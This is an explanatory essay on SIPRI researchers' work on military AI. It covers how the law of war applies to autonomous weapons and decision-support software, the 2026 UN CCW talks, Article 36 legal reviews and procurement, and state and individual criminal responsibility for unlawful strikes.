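# SIPRI researchers on military AI: the law of war, human responsibility and export controls

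## The researchers and the rules of war they interpret

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) is an independent institute that studies conflict, armaments, arms control and disarmament, and has operated since 1966. It works from open sources and writes largely for policymakers. Its governing board disclaims responsibility for the views in its publications, leaving that responsibility to the authors.

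Laura Bruun, Netta Goussac, Marta Bo and Kolja Brockmann have all written for SIPRI on military AI. Bruun, Bo and Goussac wrote *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2023) together, though their backgrounds differed. Bruun was then a researcher in SIPRI's Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme. She had joined in 2020 from Airwars, a London organisation where she assessed reports of civilian casualties from US and Russian airstrikes in Syria and Iraq. Goussac was special counsel at a law firm, Lexbridge Lawyers, after seven years in the Australian government's Office of International Law and six at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Bo was an associate senior researcher at SIPRI who also held a post at the Asser Institute in The Hague. She had just finished a four-year project on autonomous weapons and war crimes, and she trains judges and prosecutors.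 Brockmann works on export controls in SIPRI's arms trade programme.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

States have never agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. The SIPRI researchers' working definition is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. The definition depends on which tasks the machine does alone, so a drone that flies itself but waits for a person to choose the target falls outside it.

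Three features of an autonomous weapon matter for the law. It works from a target profile, the set of sensor readings that its makers or users have defined as a target. Its surroundings partly trigger the force, since it fires when something matches the profile. And it can strike without a person's involvement, although someone may watch and be able to override it. Unlike a gunner, who chooses a point on the map, the user of an autonomous weapon chooses a description and an area, and may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, where, or when.

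This leaves out a good deal of military AI, including decision-support systems, which are software that informs a human targeting decision but applies no force itself. According to a SIPRI text on the UN talks, the description of autonomous weapons now under discussion there would not cover such systems, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza.

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs attacks. It limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight and protects people who do not fight. Most of the relevant rules appear in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and have counterparts in customary law.

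The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. It protects civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting, and it protects fighters who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they have surrendered or are wounded or sick. An object can be military by nature, like a tank, or become military through its location, purpose or use, like a bridge or a pick-up truck, in which case it can also lose that status. A second rule forbids indiscriminate attacks, which are those not aimed at a specific military objective and those using a weapon that cannot be aimed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Under the rule of precautions, those who plan or decide on an attack must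 do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one.

Each of these rules requires someone to make a judgement. With an autonomous weapon, that person may have to make it earlier, when they know less about what conditions will be at the time of the strike.

### What people may delegate

For the 2023 study, Bruun and colleagues drew on proposals that states had submitted to the UN talks and on a workshop in Stockholm on 10–11 November 2022. Twenty-seven legal experts from states, international organisations and universities attended under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Readers therefore learn that "a handful" of experts held some view but cannot check which governments those experts advise. Bruun and colleagues concede that the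 format favoured English speakers and that some smaller governments had no legal adviser to spare. The British foreign ministry paid for the project, and Britain is one of the states whose reading of the law the study sets out. I would treat the study as a good account of the debate, and its statements that states "seem to agree" as descriptions of that debate rather than rulings on the law.

The researchers first ask what IHL permits people to hand over to machines. They find nothing in treaty or customary law that stops people from using autonomous functions to inform, support and carry out parts of a targeting decision. They also find wide agreement that this permission has limits, and four reasons for thinking so.

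One reason given for requiring people to apply the rules of war is the wording of Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and those are people. Another is that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. As one participant put it, "the law does not bite on machines". A third is that some rules require a reading of the situation, such as whether a person is surrendering or whether civilian harm is excessive, which on this view no set of technical indicators can capture. The last reason is ethical and rests on the Martens Clause, which invokes "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". States disagree about what the clause implies for autonomous weapons.

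The textual reason shows that a person must decide, but gives little guidance on when. A commander who activates a weapon at dawn has planned and decided on an attack, even if the weapon strikes hours later. The United States and the United Kingdom argue similarly that the rules allow heavy reliance on autonomous functions so long as the decision reflects human agency and someone remains accountable. In their view, people may exercise their judgement well in advance if the technology and circumstances permit. A few states and experts add that software which estimates civilian losses, or flags gaps in the targeting information, could improve compliance.

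The two sides disagree mainly over the third reason. Several participants pointed out that to program such an estimate, someone must first put numbers on the things the law requires commanders to weigh. Participants also discussed the duty to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Most or all of the experts accepted that engineers might encode "doubt" in a weapon, for instance as a threshold below which it holds fire, but only as a safeguard in addition to human judgement.

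The study asks states to say openly whether the limits are technical or legal. Technical limits would recede as recognition software improves, but legal limits would remain however accurate it became, because the law would still require a human judgement reasonably close in time to the strike. Knowing which view a government holds changes how one understands much of the disagreement at the UN.

### One target or a class of targets

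The second question is what IHL prohibits, and the study concentrates on indiscriminate attacks. A weapon can be indiscriminate by nature, which makes any use of it unlawful, or a force can use an ordinary weapon indiscriminately. States normally decide whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature in the legal review of new weapons that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. Nearly everyone accepts the test that users must be able to direct the weapon at a "specific military objective" and limit its effects. The difficulty is that the treaty does not define "specific" and the standard commentaries do not explain it.

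Lawyers have traditionally read "specific military objective" as one person or object that the attacker has identified. Some experts at the workshop thought it could also cover a class of objectives. Others objected, citing Article 51(5)(a), which forbids attackers to bombard separate and distinct military objectives as if they were one.

Suppose a commander launches a weapon whose target profile is any armoured vehicle, and confines it to a given area. On the class reading, "armoured vehicles in this area" can be the specific objective, and the first tank the weapon finds there is a lawful target. This fits the position of the United States, which accepts that the user need not know about a particular target at activation, provided the weapon keeps to its profile and to a set area. On the narrow reading, three tanks on three different roads are three objectives, and a single mission against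 all of them may be unlawful.

The study does not dwell on a difficulty with the narrow reading. Article 51(5)(a) covers objectives in a city, town, village or other area with a similar concentration of civilians, so it counts heavily against a commander over a town, but its wording hardly applies over empty desert. If "specific" always meant one object identified beforehand, the rule would come close to outlawing autonomous weapons as such, since not knowing the exact target is part of what defines them. Many states would welcome that result, but a single adjective is weak support for it.

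Even under the class reading, using the weapon may be unlawful, because it could strike an armoured ambulance that matches a crude target profile or a tank whose crew is trying to surrender. It also matters what counts as an attack, since each new attack requires a new legal assessment and new precautions. The United States has argued that one firing may be only part of an attack and that activating a weapon may not be an attack. Some workshop participants held that every shot is an attack. If they are right, someone has to make a new assessment before the weapon hits a second vehicle an hour after the first, and nobody can do that if the weapon is out of radio contact.

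The experts agreed that a "predictably unpredictable" weapon, such as one that targets everything that moves, is unlawful. They disagreed about weapons that keep learning after deployment. At least a handful called these indiscriminate however they are used, while a few thought self-learning could make a weapon more reliable if testing and review came first. Most wanted to focus more on how forces use a weapon and less on its built-in features. They also found attacks on objects that are military by nature less troubling, since a tank remains a military object while the weapon is in the air.

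### What a user must know

The third question concerns the person who sends the weapon out. Workshop participants listed six things a user should be aware of:

- the kinds of people or objects the weapon could strike in its period and area of operation
- what will influence whether and when it strikes
- what in the environment could affect how it functions
- how and when the user can still intervene
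- the facts that bear on whether the attack is lawful
- the risk of malfunction, error and misidentification

Several participants thought it neither legally necessary nor practical to require deep knowledge of the programming. The law does not require certainty about the outcome. Commanders must judge in good faith on the information reasonably available to them, and some states have proposed that a user be "reasonably" or "sufficiently" certain of the effects. Nobody has said how much doubt that allows. The study cites the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol, under which even slight doubt about a target obliges a commander to seek more information, a demanding standard for someone who will not see the target.

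The answer matters when something goes wrong. States and experts appear to concur that an unintended strike does not breach IHL if nobody willed or foresaw the error and the party had taken enough care beforehand. Without a standard of care and foresight it is hard to tell an accident from a violation, and Bruun and colleagues lean, cautiously, towards spelling one out. (Who answers for a violation is a separate problem.)

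States also disagree over the timing of precautions. Some infer from the duty to cancel an attack that goes wrong that a person must be involved while the weapon applies force. Germany has argued that human intervention is not always necessary if users are sufficiently sure that the weapon will behave foreseeably and lawfully, and that a weapon may switch itself off. Some experts would apply the duty at the design stage, requiring developers to build weapons that users can still stop. Others regard a fail-safe as just one characteristic a commander considers when choosing a weapon.

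States answer nearly all of these questions by saying that it depends on the context. The researchers therefore recommend that governments argue from concrete scenarios, with a given weapon, target and environment, and say what they would allow. Such exercises could also show which of a government's limits come from law and which from ethics or policy.

### The two tiers

Bruun ran an exercise of this kind in January 2024. She wrote *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun 2024) to help states with the idea, then gaining support at the UN, of prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating all others. Governments interpret this idea differently. In her version, the first tier bans types and uses that would be unlawful in all circumstances, and the second places limits and requirements on everything else.

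The participants considered two hypothetical loitering munitions, weapons that circle over an area until they find a target. One, Alpha-100, searches for enemy tanks for up to two hours and recognises them with 85 per cent accuracy. Most participants tolerated it, even if communications were cut and nobody could call it back, provided no civilians were in the area. Some wanted to limit it to objects that are large, stationary and of significant military value. A few objected to striking crewed tanks at all, because they considered it dehumanising for such a weapon to harm people, even indirectly.

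A variant of the same munition targets pick-up trucks in military use, in places where civilians might be present. Everyone asked for much stricter controls, and more than half said that nobody should ever design or use an autonomous weapon for such targets. This variant was 88 per cent accurate, slightly better than the basic tank hunter, so accuracy can't have been their main worry. A truck that carries fighters at noon may carry a family at two, so the user's judgement can become out of date. Those who opposed a complete ban replied that tight limits on area, duration and scale could deal with this, and that the alternative to the autonomous weapon might be worse.

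The other munition, Beta-100, targeted people, and participants disagreed about whether any such use is acceptable. Most agreed that autonomous weapons should in principle never target civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities, although soldiers may attack them under IHL.

Bruun concludes that states could build both tiers around human agency, which she defines as the ability to reasonably anticipate and control what the weapon does. This is her own proposal, based on views that a small group of participants seemed to share. She thanks 22 experts by name, at least four of whom had also attended the 2022 workshop. She notes that most participants were IHL lawyers, so they often raised ethical objections but didn't explain them in depth. She also records the worry that discussing limits on a weapon already normalises it.

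### Where the UN talks stand

States discuss these questions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty with separate protocols on incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its members held expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 and then set up a formal group of governmental experts. In 2019 that group adopted 11 guiding principles. Under these principles, IHL applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all others, humans must retain responsibility because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and the interaction between people and machines should ensure lawful use. The principles left open whether there should be a treaty on autonomous weapons. The group later began drafting a "rolling text" of possible elements, which it revised from session to session.

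Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, interviewed state representatives from every UN regional group and non-governmental organisations ahead of the decision due at the end of 2026. They found that governments weigh many considerations in private but voice few of them. As a result, the public debate looks like a simple choice between negotiating a treaty and not negotiating one, an impression Blanchard and Goussac consider false. They advise governments to develop positions on the whole range of options and be open about them, but do not recommend a particular option. They also advise anyone who wants an instrument of any kind to build on the rolling text, and say policy on these weapons should take account of the risks AI poses in decisions to use force more generally.

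The CCW review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Midway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Farge (2026) puts the number at around 100 and names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*.

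The most detailed account of the last night comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about two o'clock the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold relies partly on corridor talk, but the news agencies' reports of the outcome match his: states will "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but have not settled whether it will bind them.

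The dropped phrase summed up the two-tiered approach in four words. States can still bring it back during the next two years, using material in the rolling text. But the delegates fought over something very close to the choice that Blanchard and Goussac called false, and it is not clear that more candour about the options would have changed Russia's position.

The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Farge it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block the result in 2028 as well. Some observers and former military officials now say states should be ready to consider a process outside the current UN framework.

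## Legal reviews, procurement and the part industry plays

Most states already have a duty to check new weapons before using them, whatever the UN talks produce by 2028. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Much of Goussac's recent work concerns how to adapt these legal reviews to AI.

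### How a review works

The duty to review a weapon falls on the state that will use it, so a government that buys a drone off the shelf must review it even if other armies already fly it. The treaty doesn't specify who conducts the review. Some states have a standing committee, and others rely on one official. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, even allows for a review by a commander in the field with a legal adviser, though he doubts they would know enough about a complex AI system.

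The treaty does not define "weapon", "means" or "method" of warfare either. Roughly, a weapon or means of warfare is the equipment, and a method is the way a force fights with it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) concluded that reviewers most likely need to treat an autonomous weapon as both equipment and a method. A reviewer can learn a good deal about a rifle by examining it, but to judge an autonomous weapon they also need to know where the force will send it and how people will supervise it.

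Governments generally agree that reviews should start early and that a state should conduct one when it first acquires a weapon, takes on a new legal obligation, modifies the weapon sufficiently, or learns something new about its performance. The reviewer compares the weapon's normal or expected use with the protocol and with every other rule that binds the state. States disagree about whether those rules include human rights law in wartime. A state cannot lawfully field a weapon if every use would break the law, and it has to restrict the weapon if only some uses would. Practitioners told Boulanin and colleagues that such conditional approvals, known as "yellow-lighted" reviews, were becoming more common, notably for autonomous weapons.

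A conditional approval leaves work for the commander and for the legal advisers whom Article 82 of the protocol requires states to make available. Boulanin and colleagues say that autonomous weapons require reviewers to know more about the battlefield and advisers to know more about the weapon. They warn that, in the handover, each group may assume the other has dealt with a problem.

### Who must review, and who does

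When states drafted the protocol in the 1970s, some wanted an international mechanism to judge new weapons. The proposal found little support, according to *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), a post that Goussac wrote with Rain Liivoja of the University of Queensland. Article 36 made judging new weapons a national task instead.

The protocol has more than 170 parties, yet Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. The real number may be higher, since governments rarely publicise their reviews. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol but do review their weapons. The United States set up its procedure in 1974, three years before the protocol existed. It treats reviews as policy, and has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel calls reviews the best way for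 a state to ensure it uses only lawful weapons, but has not said that customary law requires it to conduct them.

A rule becomes customary law when states generally follow it in the belief that the law requires them to. Wide membership of a treaty can count as evidence of custom, and Buchan adds that the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 already contained a duty of review. But when nearly every state has joined a treaty, there are few non-members whose conduct could show that the rule exists independently of the treaty. Most parties to this treaty seem not to comply with the duty of review, and neither of the two non-members known to conduct reviews accepts a legal duty to do so, so the claim that the duty is customary law looks weak.

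In *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, Goussac and Liivoja (2026) derive a duty to review from Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which also binds states outside the protocol. It obliges states to "respect and to ensure respect for" the law of war. They argue that a state that fields an AI system without assessing whether its forces can use it lawfully has failed to take a reasonable step to prevent violations. Buchan agrees that the article requires a review before fielding, but considers this duty narrower than the one in Article 36, which starts at the study stage and covers all international law. Goussac and Liivoja point out that the duty under Common Article 1 is wider in other respects, because it is not confined to weapons or to the time before use. It therefore suits software that fits no category or changes after delivery.

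The low numbers and the secrecy lead to the main objection to relying on reviews. Article 36 (2016), a British non-profit that shares the provision's name, told UN delegates that civil society groups and a few states doubted whether better national reviews were the best approach to autonomous weapons. Each government applies its own reading of the law to its own weapons. Two armies could follow excellent review procedures and still disagree about whether "armoured vehicles in this area" is a specific military objective.

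Goussac and Liivoja largely accept this, and call reviews "essential but insufficient". They write that a review applies existing law and cannot create new standards or bring states to a common interpretation. They defend reviews as the main way for a state to show that its forces can use its military AI lawfully, because no international body checks such systems the way inspectors check nuclear and chemical weapons. For reviews to serve that purpose, states would have to disclose how, when and against which standards they conduct them, though they could keep the findings secret.

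Buchan sees legal reviews as useful to the armed forces themselves. He describes a review as a "dyadic process" that can also inform commanders how to use a complex technology lawfully. If so, secrecy matters less, because commanders can read reviews that the public never sees. Commanders in the many states with no known review procedure do not get this benefit.

Australia has tried to spread the practice through three voluntary expert meetings, in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025. The second drew experts from eight states, a small share of the 170 states. Goussac co-wrote the report on it, *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024). At the third, government experts described their own procedures to one another (*Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025).

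### Testing a weapon that depends on its surroundings

Lawyers disagree about whether a review should cover the rules on attacks. The United States and some scholars argue that forces can use most weapons either lawfully or unlawfully, and that the user is responsible for using them lawfully. Others, including the Netherlands, would reject or restrict a weapon if the reviewer doubted that their forces could follow the rules on attacks when using it.

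Most of the 2021 report describes positions like these, but here Boulanin and colleagues argue for one. Engineers who define a target profile make part of the judgement about distinction long before an attack, and the user depends on their choices. They therefore recommend that reviews of autonomous weapons cover distinction, proportionality and precautions. A review that left these out probably couldn't deal with a weapon like the tank-hunting munition in Bruun's 2024 exercise, which most participants tolerated only in places without civilians.

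A reviewer who takes this advice still has to decide what to test. If the law allows a machine to apply the rules itself, the reviewer has to test whether the weapon can tell a tank from an ambulance well enough. If only people may apply the rules, the test is whether the weapon's design helps or hinders its user in doing so. A very accurate weapon that gives its user no idea of what it will strike might pass the first test and fail the second.

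Either way, the results are statistical. Boulanin and colleagues ask whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5 per cent of the time can pass review, and the practitioners they consulted said it depends on the case. Some experts would compare the machine's performance with a human's, which might favour the machine. Others think people should tolerate fewer errors from a machine than from a soldier.

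An error rate also holds only for conditions like those of the test. According to Goussac and Liivoja, AI systems are often opaque, so nobody can inspect the reasoning behind an output, and brittle, so they perform worse when conditions differ from the training data. An adversary may also have tampered with that data, causing mistakes that ordinary tests would miss. Simulation is cheaper than field trials and can cover more situations, but no one can model every combination of weather, clutter, civilian activity and enemy deception. Some governments think the manufacturer's documents may be enough, but the ICRC recommends independent evidence, which some states can't easily afford.

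### A model retrained after approval

Suppose a state approves a loitering munition for use against tanks in open country. A month into a war, the supplier retrains the target-recognition model on footage from the munition's missions and sends the state the new version. The airframe, warhead and orders stay the same. Does the state have to repeat its legal review of the weapon?

Article 36 covers "new" weapons but does not define when an update makes an existing weapon new. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states and experts have proposed a test under which an update most likely needs a review if it changes the weapon's functioning or behaviour in a way that affects how the law of war applies. Adding pick-up trucks to the target profile would clearly meet this test, while fixing the battery monitor would not.

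The retrained tank model is harder to classify, because nobody can tell from the retraining alone what has changed. Its overall accuracy might rise from 85 to 90 per cent while it starts to mistake tractors for armoured vehicles, an error that bears directly on distinction. So the state has to test the model before it can decide whether to review it, and the tests have to count errors that endanger civilians separately from missed tanks. If the results stay within the limits of the original approval, a short written confirmation may be enough. If they don't, or if the footage exposed a fault in the old version, the state should conduct a full review, because new information about performance is already an accepted reason for one.

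That is one way to apply the proposed test, but the law is not settled, and Goussac and Liivoja still listed the question as open in 2026. The question becomes harder when a weapon adjusts itself after each mission, because the approved version may last only a day. Several states have told the UN group that a weapon must not learn to override its commander's limits during use. Boulanin and colleagues found that milder forms of learning, such as retraining between operations, had received too little attention. One expert has raised the idea of continual reviews in the field, which would require lawyers and testers close to the fighting.

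### Software that only advises

It is uncertain whether Article 36 applies to decision-support systems. The software applies no force, so on a narrow reading it is no more a weapon than a map is. But a headquarters that starts choosing targets from machine-generated lists has changed how it fights, which resembles a new method of warfare.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the two technologies across the phases of targeting, examining how each shapes human decisions about force, what risk of unintended harm it carries and which legal issues it raises. Bruun and Bo (2025) explain in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* that an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target causes harm directly, whereas a decision support system's faulty recommendation does so only if someone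 acts on it. They add that the speed and scale of these systems leave users less time to catch mistakes, which narrows the difference in practice.

Goussac and Liivoja warn against letting the wording of Article 36 decide whether a system needs a legal review. Their 2025 post favours a functional approach, credited to the Australian expert Damian Copeland. A state would list what the system does, ask whether international law regulates any of those functions, and assess whether its forces can comply with the relevant rules. Under this approach, software that recommends targets would clearly need a review. Vestner and Rossi likewise argue in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* that reviews of AI used in relation to targeting must assess compliance with targeting law. Reviewing such software is sensible policy, but whether Article 36 requires it remains arguable, and Common Article 1 gives a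 firmer basis for the obligation.

A review of such software might, for example, look for bias, which Bruun and Bo define as a systematic and unfair leaning towards or against certain groups. They describe two ways in which it leads to harm. A system may mistake civilians for threats, for instance if its designers treated prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where migrant workers commonly use them. It may also fail to notice civilians. If the training data contains few people in wheelchairs, software that estimates how many civilians are near a target may miss them, and the commander will judge proportionality using a count that is too low.

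The rule of precautions requires parties to take "constant care" to spare civilians. Bruun and Bo tentatively argue that this means the whole civilian population in its diversity, so reducing bias may be a legal obligation as well as good practice. They don't specify what the obligation would require. Their basic point is sound, though, because a commander who knows that a system overlooks some civilians but relies on it without checks is hardly taking constant care.

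They propose different remedies for the two technologies. Users of decision-support systems need several layers of verification. Users of autonomous weapons may be unable to check anything after activation, so they should confine the weapons to situations that do not depend on judging human behaviour, such as attacks on clearly identifiable military objects away from civilians. More representative data would help in both cases, but collecting it may mean more surveillance of the local population.

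### Buying as a point of leverage

A reviewer can't look for bias in training data that the supplier refuses to hand over, and the contract largely determines what the supplier must provide. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, therefore used policy documents, interviews and a closed workshop to study how armed forces buy AI. The Canadian defence department and the Dutch defence ministry paid for the work.

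The researchers give three reasons why procurement matters. Militaries and suppliers often make design choices during procurement that later determine whether forces can use a system lawfully. Suppliers need to know what their customers expect. Legal reviews and independent tests already take place during or alongside procurement.

Governments are trying to buy faster. Traditional procurement suits large hardware and can take many years. The US Air Force's F-35 programme, for example, began in the mid-1990s and delivered its first aircraft in 2011. Britain's 2024 procurement model allows at most five years for equipment and three for digital programmes, with a preference for fielding a minimum version quickly and then improving it. Goussac and Boulanin observe that the procurement model does not explain how Britain's commitments on responsible AI fit in. Improving systems after fielding them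 also means that the retraining problem will arise routinely. However, Britain has started a pilot platform, the AI Model Arena, to test AI models against defence ministry benchmarks.

Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states write their legal duties and AI principles into every stage of procurement, above all the technical requirements and the contract. A contract can provide for new assessments as the software changes and require the supplier to share the documents that legal reviewers need. They also recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols, and discuss procurement in international forums. The researchers took these proposals to the UN expert group in March 2026, at a side event that SIPRI held with the Canadian defence department.

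The researchers concede that it is hard to establish how states carry out their commitments when they speed up procurement. The study makes a good case that procurement gives governments leverage, but there is little evidence so far that they use it. Their leverage must also vary. A large military that funds a system's development can demand access to data, while a small state that buys a finished product may have to accept what the vendor offers.

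### "Lawful by design" and its limits

Many governments now want companies to consider the law of war while designing a system, an approach called "lawful by design". Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, support the aim but find that the term has no settled meaning. It could mean coding legal rules into the software, conducting legal reviews during design, or requiring companies to meet set standards. They fear that states will use the idea to leave legal compliance to their suppliers.

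Bruun and Goussac found little mention of the law of war on the websites and recruitment pages of companies including Anduril, Palantir, Helsing, Anthropic and Lockheed Martin. This is weak evidence that the companies lack legal expertise, since they can employ specialists without advertising for them. But it does suggest that few firms see such expertise as a selling point, and the researchers accept that demand from governments could change that.

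Their argument about design is stronger, because it would hold even if a company's staff were experts in the law of war. Whether an attack is lawful depends on the system, the way people use it and the circumstances. A munition with excellent safeguards can still contribute to a violation if it was designed for open country and a force uses it in a city, or if its operators do not understand its limits. Bruun and Goussac also stress that the law of war applies primarily to states, and the legal liability of companies is a separate matter. A government therefore needs to check suppliers' claims itself, through independent tests, legal reviews and contracts that require disclosure.

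That advice is hard to follow when the supplier has most of the data and the engineers. Goussac and Liivoja see the same dependence as a weakness of legal reviews, because the state remains responsible for them but industry has much of the knowledge needed to carry them out. SIPRI (2026) reports that its AI programme brought officials, companies and academics together behind closed doors in September 2026 to discuss cooperation on lawful design. The programme plans to recommend ways to turn legal commitments into guidance for industry.

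Companies also take part in international discussions about the rules themselves. In *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture*, an essay SIPRI published on 26 November 2026, Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun warn that this participation could turn into undue influence over policies, norms and standards, which they call regulatory capture. They see clear advantages in consulting the people who build the technology. States have insisted that they alone make decisions on governance, but Blanchard and Bruun reply that formal control does not guarantee independent decisions. Officials also need enough knowledge of their own to set the terms on which companies take part. States will have to set those terms soon, because a UN General Assembly committee voted in October for structured dialogues on military AI in Geneva in 2027 and 2028.

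## Who answers for an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon

Legal reviews and careful contracts make unlawful attacks less likely but cannot rule them out. States at the UN talks agree that people must remain responsible for such attacks, but have said much less about how this would work. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) examined that question in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, drawing on an online workshop and interviews with officials and legal scholars. The Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries paid for the project.

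The researchers distinguish two meanings of responsibility. The first is the duties that states and individuals must meet when they develop and use a weapon, such as verifying a target. The second is accountability, or who bears the legal consequences after a violation. UN delegates have mostly debated the duties, but accountability depends on them because nobody can establish a breach without knowing what the law required. If lawyers cannot agree whether "armoured vehicles in this area" is a specific military objective, they will also disagree about whether the commander who attacked them broke the law.

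A single unlawful attack can give rise to both state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility. A state is responsible for every breach of international law attributable to it, but individuals are criminally responsible only for serious violations that amount to war crimes.

### When the state answers

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules on state responsibility in articles it adopted in 2001. Lawyers widely regard the articles as customary law, though they do not bind states as a treaty would. Under the articles, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. It must then stop the wrongful act and make full reparation for the injury.

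Under the articles, fault, such as intent or carelessness, matters only if the breached rule requires it, and the rules on attacks differ on this. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive civilian harm, so a strike that unexpectedly kills fifty people does not in itself breach it. Under the rule of distinction, civilians "shall not be the object of attack". Some lawyers think this covers only deliberate attacks, in which case a mistaken strike would not breach it. A reckless strike might still breach the ban on indiscriminate attacks, and a careless one might breach the duty to take precautions.

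Governments disagree about how the law treats malfunctions. Bo and colleagues quote the United States as saying that unintended harm from an accident or equipment failure "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland has said that states remain responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons and the resulting harm, including when a malfunction is the cause. These positions are closer than they sound, since Switzerland's statement is also about unlawful acts. Governments still dispute whether a malfunction can make an attack unlawful when everyone involved took proper care.

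Soldiers' conduct counts as the state's, but a private developer's normally does not unless the developer acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or the state later adopts the conduct as its own. Engineers on a government project who build a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective would probably meet this test, but a company that sells a finished drone to any willing buyer probably would not.

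Soldiers launch the weapon, and their conduct is attributable to the state whatever the developer's status. That status therefore matters mainly when the soldiers did everything right and the fault lay in the code. Even then, the state may answer for its own omissions, such as skipping the legal review or doing too little to make companies respect the law of war. Other states rarely pursue such omissions unless an unlawful attack follows, because until then no state has suffered an injury.

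### The elements of a war crime

To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove a material element (what the person did and sometimes its result) and a mental element (the person's state of mind). The prosecutor must also show that the defendant took part in a way the law recognises, such as committing, ordering or assisting the crime.

Two treaties supply the main definitions. Additional Protocol I lists "grave breaches" that states must punish in their own courts, unless they hand the suspects over to another state. The Rome Statute created the International Criminal Court (ICC) and defines the crimes it can try. An unlawful attack is a grave breach under the protocol only if it kills or injures civilians, but under the Rome Statute it is enough to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, even if the weapon misses. That could help a prosecutor who cannot prove how opaque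 software led to a death. The statute is more demanding than the protocol for disproportionate attacks, because the expected harm must be "clearly" excessive compared with the "overall" military advantage.

Neither treaty defines a separate crime of indiscriminate attack based on a failure to distinguish, or makes it a crime to neglect precautions. Such neglect can serve only as evidence that a commander meant to hit civilians. The law is also unsettled on whether someone commits a war crime by failing to stop an attack. The protocol requires states to punish grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so, but the drafters of the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions. This matters for autonomous weapons because their users may do little except watch and intervene.

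### One strike and five states of mind

A munition whose target profile is armoured vehicles might strike a tractor pulling a metal trailer and kill the family riding in it. The legal result would depend largely on what the person who launched it knew and wanted.

| The user's state of mind | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute | State responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose:** knows the software mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles and uses it to kill farmers | War crime | War crime | Yes |
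| **Virtual certainty:** wants to destroy tanks, but knows the munition will also attack tractors on the road | War crime | War crime | Yes |
| **Recklessness:** has read that the software sometimes confuses the two, knows farmers may be out, and takes an unjustified risk | War crime on the prevailing reading, though disputed | Probably not a war crime, but disputed | Likely, for an indiscriminate attack or poor precautions |
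| **Negligence:** never read the warning, although a careful officer would have | Not a war crime | Not a war crime | Likely, for poor precautions; a breach of distinction is disputed |
| **Unforeseeable accident:** took proper care, and no reasonable testing would have revealed the problem | Not a war crime | Not a war crime | Probably none for the strike itself, though states disagree about malfunctions |

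The dispute about recklessness is over the wording of two treaties. The protocol requires the attacker to act "wilfully". The ICRC's commentary extends this to a person who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen, and international tribunals have agreed. The Rome Statute's general rule requires "intent and knowledge", which includes awareness that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Many scholars conclude that this excludes recklessness. Others argue that the statute's crimes of unlawful attack may cover *dolus eventualis*, a civil-law concept in which someone foresees a harmful result and accepts or reconciles themselves to it. A national court applying the protocol's standard could therefore convict an officer whom the ICC would acquit on the same evidence.

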